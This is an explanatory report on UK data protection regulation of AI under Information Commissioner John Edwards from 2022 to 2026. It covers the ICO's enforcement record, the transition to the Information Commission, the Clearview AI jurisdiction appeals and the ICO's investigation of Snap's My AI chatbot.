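# John Edwards and the UK Information Commissioner's Office on Generative AI, 2022–2026

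## Edwards, his office and the law it applied to AI

John Edwards was the UK's Information Commissioner from January 2022 to June 2026. The Commissioner ran the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulated data protection and freedom of information until the Information Commission took over its work on 30 September 2026. Edwards is a New Zealander and had previously held the equivalent post in New Zealand, Privacy Commissioner, for almost eight years. ChatGPT came out in his eleventh month as Information Commissioner, and from then on much of his job was working out how a law that predated such systems applied to the companies that build them.

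Parliament had passed no AI statute. A government white paper of March 2023 asked existing regulators to apply general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness within their own fields, and set up no AI regulator. The ICO's field was unusually wide because data protection law covers the use of personal data in almost any industry. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Developers train large language models on text collected in bulk, much of it by web scraping (the automated copying of content from websites), and that text is full of names, opinions, photographs and medical histories. A finished model can produce statements about real people, some of them false, and its users type in more personal data. All of this fell to the ICO. When Edwards left office, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (Stan, 2026) described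 him as an AI regulator, although no statute gave him that title. The description was fair, but his remit excluded risks that involve nobody's personal data, such as a model's usefulness to someone building a weapon.

### What the law asks of an AI company

The main source of duties is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit and has since amended. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. A developer that scrapes the web to train a model is normally the controller for that training. A business that puts someone else's model into its app is usually the controller for at least some of what its customers type.

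A controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data, from the grounds listed in the UK GDPR. Consent is the best known, but it hardly works for scraping because the developer has no contact with the people whose words it copies. Developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The developer must have a real interest in using the data, the use must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. AI developers have the most trouble with the last condition, because people who posted on a forum in 2009 did not expect their posts to be used to train AI and cannot object if they do not know about it.

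Other duties apply whatever the lawful basis. Controllers must tell people what they do with their data, keep it accurate, collect no more than they need, and respond when someone asks to see, correct or erase it. They need a further legal justification to use some kinds of information, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person. Before any high-risk use, they must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes the planned use, the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. The UK GDPR also applies to companies abroad if they offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. This matters for AI because most large developers are American or Chinese.

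### Notices, fines and appeals

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the regulator its powers, most of which take the form of notices. An information notice compels a company to answer questions, and an assessment notice lets officials inspect what it does. An enforcement notice is a binding order to take or stop specified actions, and it can require a company to delete data. A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine. The regulator normally sends a provisional version first, such as a preliminary enforcement notice, and the company may reply before the regulator decides. The mildest measure is a reprimand, a written finding of fault with no direct legal effect.

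The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches (Erdos, 2025, *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*). The maximum is £8.7 million or 2% for some other failures, including failure to carry out a DPIA. Actual fines have stayed far below what these percentages would allow against a large technology company. The ICO's data protection fines totalled almost £40 million in 2020/21, the peak year, according to *Cause for complaint* (Erdos, 2025).

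The ICO gained new investigative powers in February 2026. Its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) lists the powers to compel witnesses to attend interviews and to request technical reports. Both could help it investigate systems whose workings only the developer can see. The maximum fine for breaching the separate rules on electronic marketing and cookies also rose to match that of the UK GDPR.

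A company that receives a notice can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which may review the facts and the regulator's judgement and can cancel or change the notice. Either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law, and after that to the Court of Appeal. People who complain to the regulator have much less recourse. The tribunal can order the regulator to progress a complaint, but will not decide whether it reached the right answer. The Open Rights Group's *DUA BILL*, a briefing from a British digital rights organisation, objected that this leaves only procedural scrutiny of a decision to do nothing. Enforcement therefore carries more legal risk for the regulator than restraint does, though this effect is presumably unintended.

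### Certainty first, and chosen priorities

Edwards held throughout that existing law covered AI. At techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023, he warned that 2024 must not become the year consumers lost trust in the technology. He told developers they could not build AI into a product without considering data protection. He also said the ICO would, where appropriate, seek fines in proportion to what a company had gained by breaking the law.

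In his last major speech as Commissioner, to a conference of privacy professionals on 25 February 2026, he said more about choosing between demands. In *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026*, Edwards (2026) recalled that on the listening tour at the start of his term, businesses and consumers had both wanted clarity, certainty and timely advice. Legal certainty had been his theme in 2022, and Bracy, in *ICO's Edwards reflects on tenure as commissioner amid rapid change*, found that it still was four years later. Edwards reasoned that a regulator of the whole economy faces more demands than it can meet, so it should choose a few areas, say openly which ones, and use whatever tool does most good there. He chose AI and biometrics, children's privacy and online tracking.

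The ICO usually issued guidance before it turned to enforcement. It published position papers on generative AI, ran a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products with its advice, and issued forecasts of coming technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision). Its 2024/25 annual report (ICO, 2025) described ease of compliance as the biggest driver of compliance. On that view, most companies that break the law do so because they find it hard to follow, and a clear explanation will lead more of them to comply than an occasional fine.

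Edwards continued to use litigation. In his speech, he cited his early fine against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the intervention over Snap's chatbot and the ongoing investigation of Grok, and he had announced a £14 million fine against Reddit the day before. But he called protracted litigation slow and resource-intensive, and said it often failed to give industry or the public answers when they needed them. His main evidence of success was a change in company behaviour. He said the ICO's work on children's data had improved online privacy for up to 11 million children. That is how many children the changes to default settings, targeted advertising and parental controls could have reached, and he did not say how much any particular child had benefited.

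### The case against the ICO's restraint

The best-known criticism of this approach is the Open Rights Group's claim, on its campaign page *Reset the ICO*, that the ICO took "regulatory action" in just one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. The page gives no source for the figure, and its complaint total does not match the official ones. Jones (2025), in *Data Protection*, a minister's written answer to the House of Lords, put the number of complaints the ICO received in 2024 at 41,271. The ICO (2024) reported completing 36,049.

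The campaigners most likely counted entries in the ICO's published complaint records, which give an outcome for each closed case. If so, their figure leaves out any enforcement that didn't begin with a complaint. In reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO noted that action can also result from other sources, such as data breaches that organisations report themselves. For 2024, Jones reported two fines under the UK GDPR, totalling £757,500, and 13 under the marketing rules, totalling £1.27 million. The campaigners' figure of one is therefore too low as a count of all the ICO's enforcement that year, but it is less misleading as a guide to what a complainant could expect. Even if all 15 fines had started with a complaint, the ICO would have issued one fine for about every 2,750 complaints it received.

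David Erdos, a Cambridge law professor, has made a similar case using the ICO's annual reports, and his figures are easier to check.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR investigations | 285 | 43 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 |
| UK GDPR fines | 3 (£13m) | 2 (£3.8m) |
| Breach reports leading to an investigation | 6% | 3% |
| Complaints with no response within 90 days | 15.2% | 70% |

The ICO issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices in 2024/25. According to Erdos, Germany and Spain each recorded more than 200 fines. These figures stop in March 2025, before the Reddit fine, and do not include changes companies make after an informal approach. Still, a lack of resources alone does not easily explain them. Investigations fell by 85% in a year when complaints rose by 6.5%, and Erdos thinks the ICO, with about 1,000 staff, is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world.

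He also suggests that weak enforcement caused the later rise in complaints, because organisations stopped worrying about the law. This is plausible but unproven. Edwards said in February 2026 that complaints had risen from just over 40,000 in 2024/25 to 66,000 so far in 2025/26, and that ombudsmen in other fields were seeing the same increase. A cause specific to data protection would not explain the increase in other fields. Enforcement was also low before Edwards took over. The Open Rights Group's own briefing counted only four GDPR fines in 2021/22, totalling £633,000, and his predecessor Elizabeth Denham was in charge for most of that year.

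The Open Rights Group argues more broadly that Edwards is too close to government. *The ICO isn’t doing its job* (delli Santi, 2026) traces this closeness to the 2021 vacancy notice, which said candidates were expected to support a deregulatory agenda, and to the June 2022 policy of mostly giving public bodies reprimands instead of fines. The ICO later declined to investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leaked spreadsheet that had exposed thousands of Afghans trying to escape the Taliban. More than 70 organisations and experts then demanded a parliamentary inquiry (Open Rights Group, *70+ organisations and experts demand action over failing ICO*). On AI, the group complained that the ICO had dropped its objections to Meta's use of personal data for training without meaningfully investigating it.

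Jones told the Lords that the ICO is not an ombudsman and uses complaints to guide its strategy without taking regulatory action on each one. In February 2026 the ICO formalised that position in a framework that sorts complaints by likely harm and records some of them for information only. The Open Rights Group and the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organisation, threatened to sue. According to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, the ICO answered that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources.

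This last claim looks open to challenge. The UK GDPR obliges the regulator to investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate", and Erdos points to case law that makes appropriateness an objective test for a tribunal to apply. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal gave the ICO two months, regardless of its other priorities, to finish investigating a council's refusal of a young person's requests for their data. A regulator can certainly rank complaints and look at some only briefly, but it is much less clear that it can file one away without forming any view on whether somebody broke the law.

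### From one Commissioner to a board

Since 1984 the regulator had been a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder is the institution. The Commissioner held every statutory power, and staff acted under delegation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent that June, abolished the post and gave its functions to the Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions.

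The Act also set the regulator's principal objective, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. In pursuing this objective, the regulator must have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the prevention of crime, public and national security, and the fact that children merit specific protection. The Open Rights Group argued during the passage of the Bill that such a list wrongly treats economic growth and data protection as rivals, and would push the regulator towards leniency. The duty requires the regulator to consider these matters but does not dictate the result. The ICO was already talking about growth and easier compliance before the duty existed, so it will be hard to tell what the duty changed.

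The most direct change for AI concerns automated decisions. The old rule generally barred organisations from leaving a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to grant a loan, entirely to a machine unless the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or the law specifically authorised it. The new rule usually allows this if the organisation tells the person, lets them put their case and contest the result, and provides a human to intervene on request. The tighter restriction still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought the Act's broad definition of research could also benefit developers by covering corporate data mining presented as science.

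The Act left much of the law unchanged. A developer still needs a lawful basis, must pass the three-part legitimate interests test if it relies on that basis, and must give people an explanation. The Act did not set up a licensing or testing regime for AI models.

Ministers brought the Act into force in stages. The Information Commission was legally established on 20 August 2025, with Edwards as its first chair, but it did not yet have the ICO's functions. Most of the data protection changes, including the new investigative powers, took effect on 5 February 2026. From 19 June, organisations had to have their own complaints procedure. In March, the government told the Lords that the transfer of functions would happen later in the spring, but it could not give a date because it had not finished appointing the board. The transfer took place on 30 September. The Department for Digital, Culture,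 Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) named Paul Arnold as interim chief executive, alongside seven non-executive members, and said that the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers would not change.

Two arguments about the board recurred in the debates. Lord Leong, for the government, said that spreading power across several people would make the regulator more resilient and more independent. Clement-Jones replied that ministers would choose most of those people and that the risk of political interference had grown. Their exchange is in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

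Neither side has a strong case on independence. Ministers had selected the Commissioner too, and the Open Rights Group's own history of the 2021 appointment shows how much a government could hope to gain from a single choice. With a board, a minister must find several sympathetic people but also has more vacancies to fill. One of the seven new non-executive directors, Scott McPherson, had been a director general in four government departments, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026). That proves nothing about his judgement, but critics will watch appointments of this kind. The Open Rights Group had wanted a parliamentary committee to make the appointments, which would have met the objection directly, but the Act left them with the Secretary of State.

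### Edwards's departure and the review that followed

The resilience argument was tested when Edwards voluntarily stepped back from his duties on 26 February 2026, the day after his keynote, while an independent investigator looked into workplace complaints about him. He resigned on 19 June. The ICO (2026) stated that the investigation had found a case to answer and that his behaviour fell short of the conduct expected from a public official. Edwards said he accepted that he had at times shown poor judgement and made "attempts at humour that were inappropriate and caused offence" (Civil Service World, *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*, 2026). Liz Kendall, then the responsible Secretary of State, publicly objected to his describing the incidents as humour (Muncaster, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*,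 2026). No previous holder of the office had resigned in this way in its 40-year history.

The office kept working as a corporation sole, though somewhat awkwardly. According to the ICO, staff continued to take decisions under the existing scheme of delegation, and Edwards remained available until 10 June for any matter that needed the Commissioner personally. On that date the ICO announced the outcome of the investigation and treated him as unable to act. A fallback provision in the 2018 Act then passed his reserved powers to the deputy commissioners, in practice to Arnold. But for more than three months, the powers that only Edwards could exercise had rested with a man under investigation. A board with collective responsibility would have avoided that. This supports the government's position, but it is a narrower point than Leong's general claim about resilience.

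Edwards was supposed to chair the new body, but the government was still recruiting a replacement when the transfer took place. On 26 November, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) still described the leadership as seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, with no chair.

On the same day, the government opened a review of the organisation's culture, accountability and governance under Karon Monaghan KC, an employment and equality barrister. Nandy (2026), Kendall's successor in overseeing the regulator, told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that the earlier investigation had upheld multiple allegations against Edwards but had dealt only with his conduct. Monaghan will examine how staff raise concerns, what happens to those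 concerns, and how the regulator and its sponsoring department deal with each other. She will not reopen the investigation or make findings about named individuals. Her report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and the government has promised to publish it.

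## The Clearview AI fine and its appeals

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition searches to police forces and security agencies. Its product finds existing photographs of a person, so it is not generative AI. When the ICO fined Clearview in May 2022, the company had no UK office and no remaining British clients, but it had scraped photographs of UK residents from the web. The litigation since then has been about whether the UK GDPR applies to such a company. The case matters to AI developers because many of them also scrape the web from abroad, and a final win for Clearview would weaken the ICO's power over some of them.

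### How the system works

The First-tier Tribunal heard evidence from Clearview's general counsel and made detailed findings about the system, which the Upper Tribunal quotes at length in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Programs called crawlers copy images from public web pages but do not get past passwords. Clearview's own general crawler avoids sites whose robots.txt file, a set of instructions for crawlers, excludes search engines, but some contractors' crawlers ignore those files. Clearview stores each image with the web address, any caption and any name and description from the social media profile. About 2% of the images still carried data showing where they were taken.

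Software then discards the images that contain no face. For each remaining face, a machine learning algorithm produces a vector, a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Similar faces have similar coordinates, so photographs of the same person end up close together in the database. To search, a client uploads a photograph. The system turns the face into a vector, compares it with the stored ones, and returns up to 120 photographs in order of similarity, with links to the pages they came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The client has to decide whether the photographs show the same person.

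Clearview's database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives a figure of more than 60 billion. A few British clients made 721 searches during a Clearview trial between June 2019 and March 2020. Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* lists the Metropolitan Police, the Ministry of Defence and the National Crime Agency among the company's past clients. By 2022 its clients were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

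### The 2022 notices

The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with the Australian regulator. In November 2021, before Edwards took office, it proposed a fine of about £17 million, close to the fixed maximum of £17.5 million. It accepted some of Clearview's objections and cut the fine to £7,552,800. That was the third largest fine the ICO had imposed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022).

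In the monetary penalty notice of 18 May 2022, the ICO (2022) found that Clearview had breached most of the main duties in the UK GDPR. Clearview had no lawful basis for using the photographs, and no further justification for using biometric data. It had not told people that it held their data, had broken the rule against keeping data for longer than necessary, and had failed to respect people's rights to see, correct and erase their data or to object to its use. It had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

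In an enforcement notice issued the same day as the fine, the ICO (2022) ordered Clearview to stop collecting and using UK residents' publicly available data and to delete what it already had. The law firm Willkie (2022) noted that Clearview must also send the ICO a DPIA before it resumes collecting or using such data. The order may be hard to carry out. After a legal settlement in Illinois in May 2022, Clearview blocked photographs linked to that state, but it could recognise them only from location data, web addresses and similar clues. Most photographs of UK residents carry no location data, and Clearview cannot tell from a face where someone lives.

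The Independent reported that Clearview's lawyers called the fine "incorrect as a matter of law" because the company no longer did business in the UK. Clearview appealed in June 2022, challenging both the ICO's jurisdiction and its findings of breach. The First-tier Tribunal considered jurisdiction first, and no court or tribunal has yet ruled on the rest of the appeal.

### The First-tier Tribunal's decision

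Jurisdiction depends on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 3 sets the law's territorial scope, which includes companies outside the UK whose use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, as far as that behaviour takes place there. Article 2 sets the material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. The exclusion at issue was for data used "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". The UK GDPR kept this exclusion with slightly different wording. The notices covered periods before and after Brexit took full effect, but the tribunals found no relevant difference between the two versions.

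The First-tier Tribunal gave its decision in October 2023, almost a year after the hearing. Clearview lost on Article 3. The tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so it counted where a person is or what they are doing as behaviour, but not their height. Clearview's clients therefore monitored behaviour when they used search results to learn where a suspect was or what the suspect was doing. In the tribunal's view, Clearview itself did no monitoring, because producing and sorting vectors was an automated, mathematical exercise. But its work was still "related to" its clients' monitoring, because they could not have done it without the database. A database of that size was bound to include people in the UK.

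The ICO then lost on Article 2. The tribunal accepted that every client used the service for law enforcement or national security, and reasoned that one government should not try to control another's activities. It concluded that Clearview's own processing was also outside the law's scope, but hardly explained why the reasoning about the clients applied to their supplier. Clearview had not relied on this argument, and its counsel later conceded that its case on jurisdiction had rested on Article 3.

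### Foreign states and their suppliers

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the ICO's appeal in June 2025 and ruled on 6 October. They allowed three of its four grounds.

| The ICO's ground of appeal | Result |
|---|---|
| Article 2 did not exclude the clients' activities | Allowed |
| Article 2 did not exclude Clearview's own processing | Allowed |
| Clearview itself monitored behaviour | Allowed |
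| The First-tier Tribunal should have considered the UK trial of 2019–20 | Dismissed |

Everybody agreed that the ICO cannot regulate a foreign police force, but they disagreed about the legal reason and whether it also protects a private supplier. The ICO read the exclusion in Article 2 as covering anything beyond the EU's powers, including the acts of foreign states. Privacy International, a British charity, had complained about Clearview in 2021, according to its *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*. It had obtained permission to intervene and argued for a narrower reading, in which the exclusion only marks the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and international law is what exempts foreign states.

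The Upper Tribunal preferred Privacy International's reading. European case law required a strict interpretation of the exclusion, and counsel for both Clearview and Privacy International had compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules need not cover non-members. The judges said the ICO would also have won on its own reading, so the intervention shaped their reasoning more than the result.

Clearview relied on comity, the principle that states respect each other's sovereignty. It argued that Article 2 exists to stop regulators from controlling foreign states "by the back door" through the companies that serve them. It also said that when a police officer uploads a photograph, the officer's work and Clearview's merge as "two sides of the same coin". The judges found that the two carry out separate tasks one after the other, and are no more merged than the parties to any other exchange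 of electronic data. They also saw no reason to look only at the moment of the search, because Clearview had scraped and sorted the photographs long before.

State immunity did not help Clearview either. It can protect a private company that acts as a state's agent or exercises sovereign authority. Clearview cited a case in which a Canadian bank had shared the immunity of Mongolia's central bank, but the Canadian bank had been the central bank's agent. Clearview's counsel expressly denied that the company was an agent of its clients or carried out state functions. Claiming otherwise would have been hard to reconcile with her argument under Article 3 that Clearview was independent of its clients and did not know what they did with the results. Clearview also had to prove that the private contractors among its clients exercised sovereign authority, and it had not done so.

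Extending the exemption to suppliers could leave them unregulated, which is a good practical reason to refuse. If Clearview worked for a British police force, separate legislation would regulate the police but not Clearview, so exempting the company from the UK GDPR would leave nobody regulating it. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* calls this an "untenable legal gap". The judges acknowledged that the gap could produce surprising results but did not need to base their decision on it.

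### What counts as monitoring

The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal on Article 3 and held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data, with no human watching, so that someone may later use it to profile a person. The judges accepted the ICO's comparison with a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby and so monitors its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording.

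In one example from the evidence, Clearview's files on a single man included two police mugshots and photographs of him smoking, performing music, sitting in a car and carrying a handgun, as well as pictures suggesting that he had a partner and a child. Clearview objected that it sorted its data by face and not by behaviour. The judges replied that anyone who wants to monitor people's behaviour will organise the data by person.

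The judges also upheld the original finding that Clearview's work is "related to" its clients' monitoring, which gave the ICO a second route to jurisdiction. Clearview's counsel conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the matter, but argued that laws that apply abroad need the narrowest tenable reading. The judges disagreed because Article 3 expressly applies abroad. They also rejected the claim that Clearview could not know how clients used its results, since its marketing materials promoted the service for investigating people.

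Clearview argued that few UK residents were likely to appear in foreign police searches, so applying the whole UK GDPR would be disproportionate. The tribunal held that proportionality does not affect whether jurisdiction exists, but can be relevant to whether a penalty is justified and how large it should be, so Clearview's objection may still matter.

The ICO lost its remaining ground because it left the British trial out of its arguments on jurisdiction, including a 77-page written response, even though it had relied on the trial in the penalty notice. The trial could have helped its case, because comity with foreign states would not have been a defence for searches made for British clients.

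### The Court of Appeal

The judges had directed that the case go back to the First-tier Tribunal for a decision on the alleged breaches, but it did not go straight back. On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, with the new Information Commission in the ICO's place. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

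*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes its account of Clearview's three grounds of appeal from Privacy International's written argument, which is partisan. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour itself and that its work is related to its clients' monitoring. Privacy International says the whole appeal fails if Clearview loses the first point. If Clearview wins the first but loses the second, it can still argue, as its third ground, that monitoring on behalf of foreign states cannot bring a supplier within the law. The Upper Tribunal had rejected a version of this argument. Clearview's counsel had accused the ICO of "jurisdictional hokey-cokey" for taking the clients' activities out of the law under Article 2 and putting them back in under Article 3. The judges answered that the foreign states stay outside the law throughout, and only their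 supplier comes within it.

Clearview has not had to pay the fine while its appeal continues, and there is no sign that it has paid. It does not appear to have deleted its UK data either. At the October hearing it was still arguing that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). By contrast, Reddit's £14.47 million fine became final in December 2026 because the company withdrew its appeal (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

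Nearly four and a half years passed between the fine and that hearing. In *London calling*, the law firm Slaughter and May called it unsurprising that the ICO had begun to settle cases to avoid such appeals, as it did with the software supplier Advanced and the outsourcing company Capita.

### What this means for AI developers abroad

Unless the Court of Appeal changes it, the law now covers a foreign company that collects and organises data about UK residents so that somebody can later profile them, even if the company has no office or customers in the UK. This would cover another face search engine, and probably many data brokers. It is much less clear that scraping text to train a language model would bring a company under the law. Clearview organises its data by person and sells it for investigating individuals. A training dataset contains a lot of personal data, but developers do not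 usually sort it by person or collect it to profile anyone, and the Upper Tribunal did not have to consider such a dataset.

Most large developers have a more obvious connection with the UK because they have an office or customers there. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions from abroad could still argue that training the model is not "related to" selling it, but the broad reading of those words in the Clearview case would weaken that argument. The ruling on monitoring therefore matters most for companies with neither an office nor customers in the UK, such as a foreign firm that compiles datasets for others to train on.

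No tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview's scraping was unlawful, although Edwards said when the ruling came out that it upheld the ICO's ability to protect people from having their data "unlawfully scraped". If the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, a new First-tier panel will have to decide that question and whether the fine was justified. Even a finding against Clearview might not apply to model training, because Clearview has to meet the stricter test for biometric data, while a developer that scrapes ordinary text will usually rely on legitimate interests.

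## Two chatbot investigations: Snap's My AI and Grok

Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, accepted that the UK GDPR applied to its chatbot, My AI. Snap had a London office and millions of UK users, so the ICO avoided the argument about jurisdiction that has delayed the Clearview case. The ICO could go straight to examining whether Snap had properly assessed the risks before releasing a generative AI product to teenagers. The investigation of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started later in the product's life, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it.

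### My AI and its teenage users

My AI appeared at the top of Snapchat's list of chats, and only paying subscribers could remove it. Users could send it text and pictures, and later voice notes. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) explains that Snap passed each message to OpenAI, whose GPT model wrote the reply. Snap also told OpenAI whether the user was under 18 and, if they shared their location, their city or region. It included some of the user's earlier messages and instructions on how the chatbot should behave. Snap then checked the reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if the reply contained any of them. If a message suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement to include in the reply.

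Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to UK subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid service, on 27 February, and to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) described My AI as the first generative AI built into a major messaging platform in the UK, and reported that Snapchat had a monthly UK audience of 21 million people.

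Children were overrepresented among My AI's first users. According to figures Snap supplied in 2024, 13 to 17-year-olds made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the seven weeks before its general release. Snap sometimes uses Snapchat+ to see how its keenest users receive a new feature, as it did with My AI.

### From informal questions to a preliminary notice

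Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March 2023, but it took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO later asked informally for Snap's DPIA, the written risk assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it. The ICO issued an information notice on 19 May and by 5 June had complete copies of four versions, the earliest dated 24 February, three days before the first release. Snap had therefore written an assessment before launch, and the dispute was about whether it was good enough.

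The ICO opened a formal investigation on 23 June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. The notice proposed that Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new DPIA complied with the law. In practice, Snap would have had to withdraw the chatbot from the UK. Edwards said the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users. Snap kept My AI available throughout. It replied to the notice in writing on 3 November, sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November, and argued its case at a hearing on 14 December.

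### What the law requires and what Snap changed

Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, a DPIA must contain four things:

- a systematic description of the planned use and its purposes
- an assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

Article 36 adds a duty to consult the regulator before starting if the DPIA indicates a high risk that the company has not mitigated.

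The ICO provisionally found all four parts of the earlier DPIAs inadequate. It said the description did not properly explain how Snap used data for advertising, how long it kept each kind of data, or what sensitive information people were likely to type in. The fourth version referred readers to Snap's data science team for the number of users affected. The fifth gave the figures and traced each type of message step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also listed retention periods. For example, Snap kept text conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account, and kept the metadata for 180 days.

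On necessity and proportionality, the ICO complained that Snap had not considered how a chatbot differs from a search box, in that people might tell it more, including things about their health or sexuality. Snap addressed this in the fifth DPIA and concluded that users would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but expressly did not endorse its conclusion. This conclusion is hard to believe, because an internal Snap document described My AI as an "AI best friend" and the fifth DPIA listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk.

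The earlier risk assessments were tables of one-word ratings, such as "probable" or "high", with no reasons. They did not cover the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers, handling sensitive data on a large scale, or users not understanding what happened to their data. In the fifth DPIA, Snap scored seven general risks for likelihood and severity, gave its reasons, and said which other safeguards it had rejected. It then went through the 15 standards of the ICO's code for online services used by children. Snap rated the risk that teenagers would see inappropriate content, including advertisements, as high before safeguards and medium after them.

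The safeguards also had problems. Snap had written that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but the first two DPIAs contained no measures specific to them. The first three DPIAs relied on a notice telling new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023, Snap removed that instruction from the notice without explaining why, though it left it on a support page. In December, it introduced a revised notice that also told teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Other measures in the fifth DPIA included age-appropriate replies, limits on homework help, and a way for parents to see whether their child used the chatbot. By February 2024, parents could also switch it off.

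### What the ICO decided

In a narrow decision dated 21 May 2024, the ICO concluded that, as of 22 November 2023, Snap had carried out a DPIA that complied with Article 35. It criticised the risk assessments in the earlier DPIAs as "cursory", but made no final finding on whether Snap had broken Article 35 by relying on them to launch My AI. It found no breach of Article 36.

The last of these findings was generous to Snap. All four earlier DPIAs recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers and marked it as "accepted", which on its face meant that Snap had to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said this was a mistake, and a senior executive explained in a signed witness statement that meetings in February 2023 had put the risk at medium and that staff had copied the wrong entry from one version to the next without noticing. The ICO remarked on inconsistencies in Snap's account and on the repetition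 of such an important error, but believed the explanation. Yet the duty to consult depends on what the DPIA "indicates", and these DPIAs indicated a high risk. Allowing companies to correct a DPIA afterwards with a witness statement also gives them less reason to make it accurate in the first place.

The ICO did not issue an enforcement notice or fine Snap. In *Snap My AI*, the data protection lawyer Boardman explains that the ICO could not issue an enforcement notice once Snap complied, because there was nothing left to order. She adds that this limit does not apply to fines and reprimands, which deal with past conduct. The ICO could also have decided whether the earlier DPIAs broke the law, and it did not explain in its decision why it didn't.

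### Did the pressure work?

The ICO presented the case as a success. In its *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, the executive director who signed the decision, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". The timing suggests that pressure worked, because Snap produced four thin DPIAs in its first three months and a thorough one less than seven weeks after the ICO threatened to stop the service. The new warning and the parental switch also changed the product, and the ICO achieved this without a ban or years of appeals.

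Other improvements were mainly to the documentation. For instance, Snap had told the ICO by July 2023 that it informed OpenAI when a user was aged 13 to 17, so this safeguard existed before the preliminary notice. Boardman summed up the ICO's view of risk assessments as "Longer is better", and suggested that companies could use language models to improve this kind of analysis and cut its cost. A company could then produce a much fuller DPIA without giving the product any more thought.

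Snap completed an adequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) almost nine months after launch and paid no penalty. Article 35 requires the assessment before the data is used so that the company can still change the design or delay the launch. The ICO did get a proper assessment from Snap, but another developer could reasonably have concluded that a poor DPIA would have few consequences as long as it wrote a better one when challenged. The ICO later used persuasion more widely, and Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten foundation model developers made or promised changes after the ICO intervened.

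The decision did not certify My AI as safe. The ICO did not assess whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data, whether it kept conversations for too long, or whether its wider use of data complied with the law. It reported no tests of the chatbot's answers. A company can comply with Article 35 and still release a product with serious risks, provided it has assessed them reasonably and consults the regulator if they remain high.

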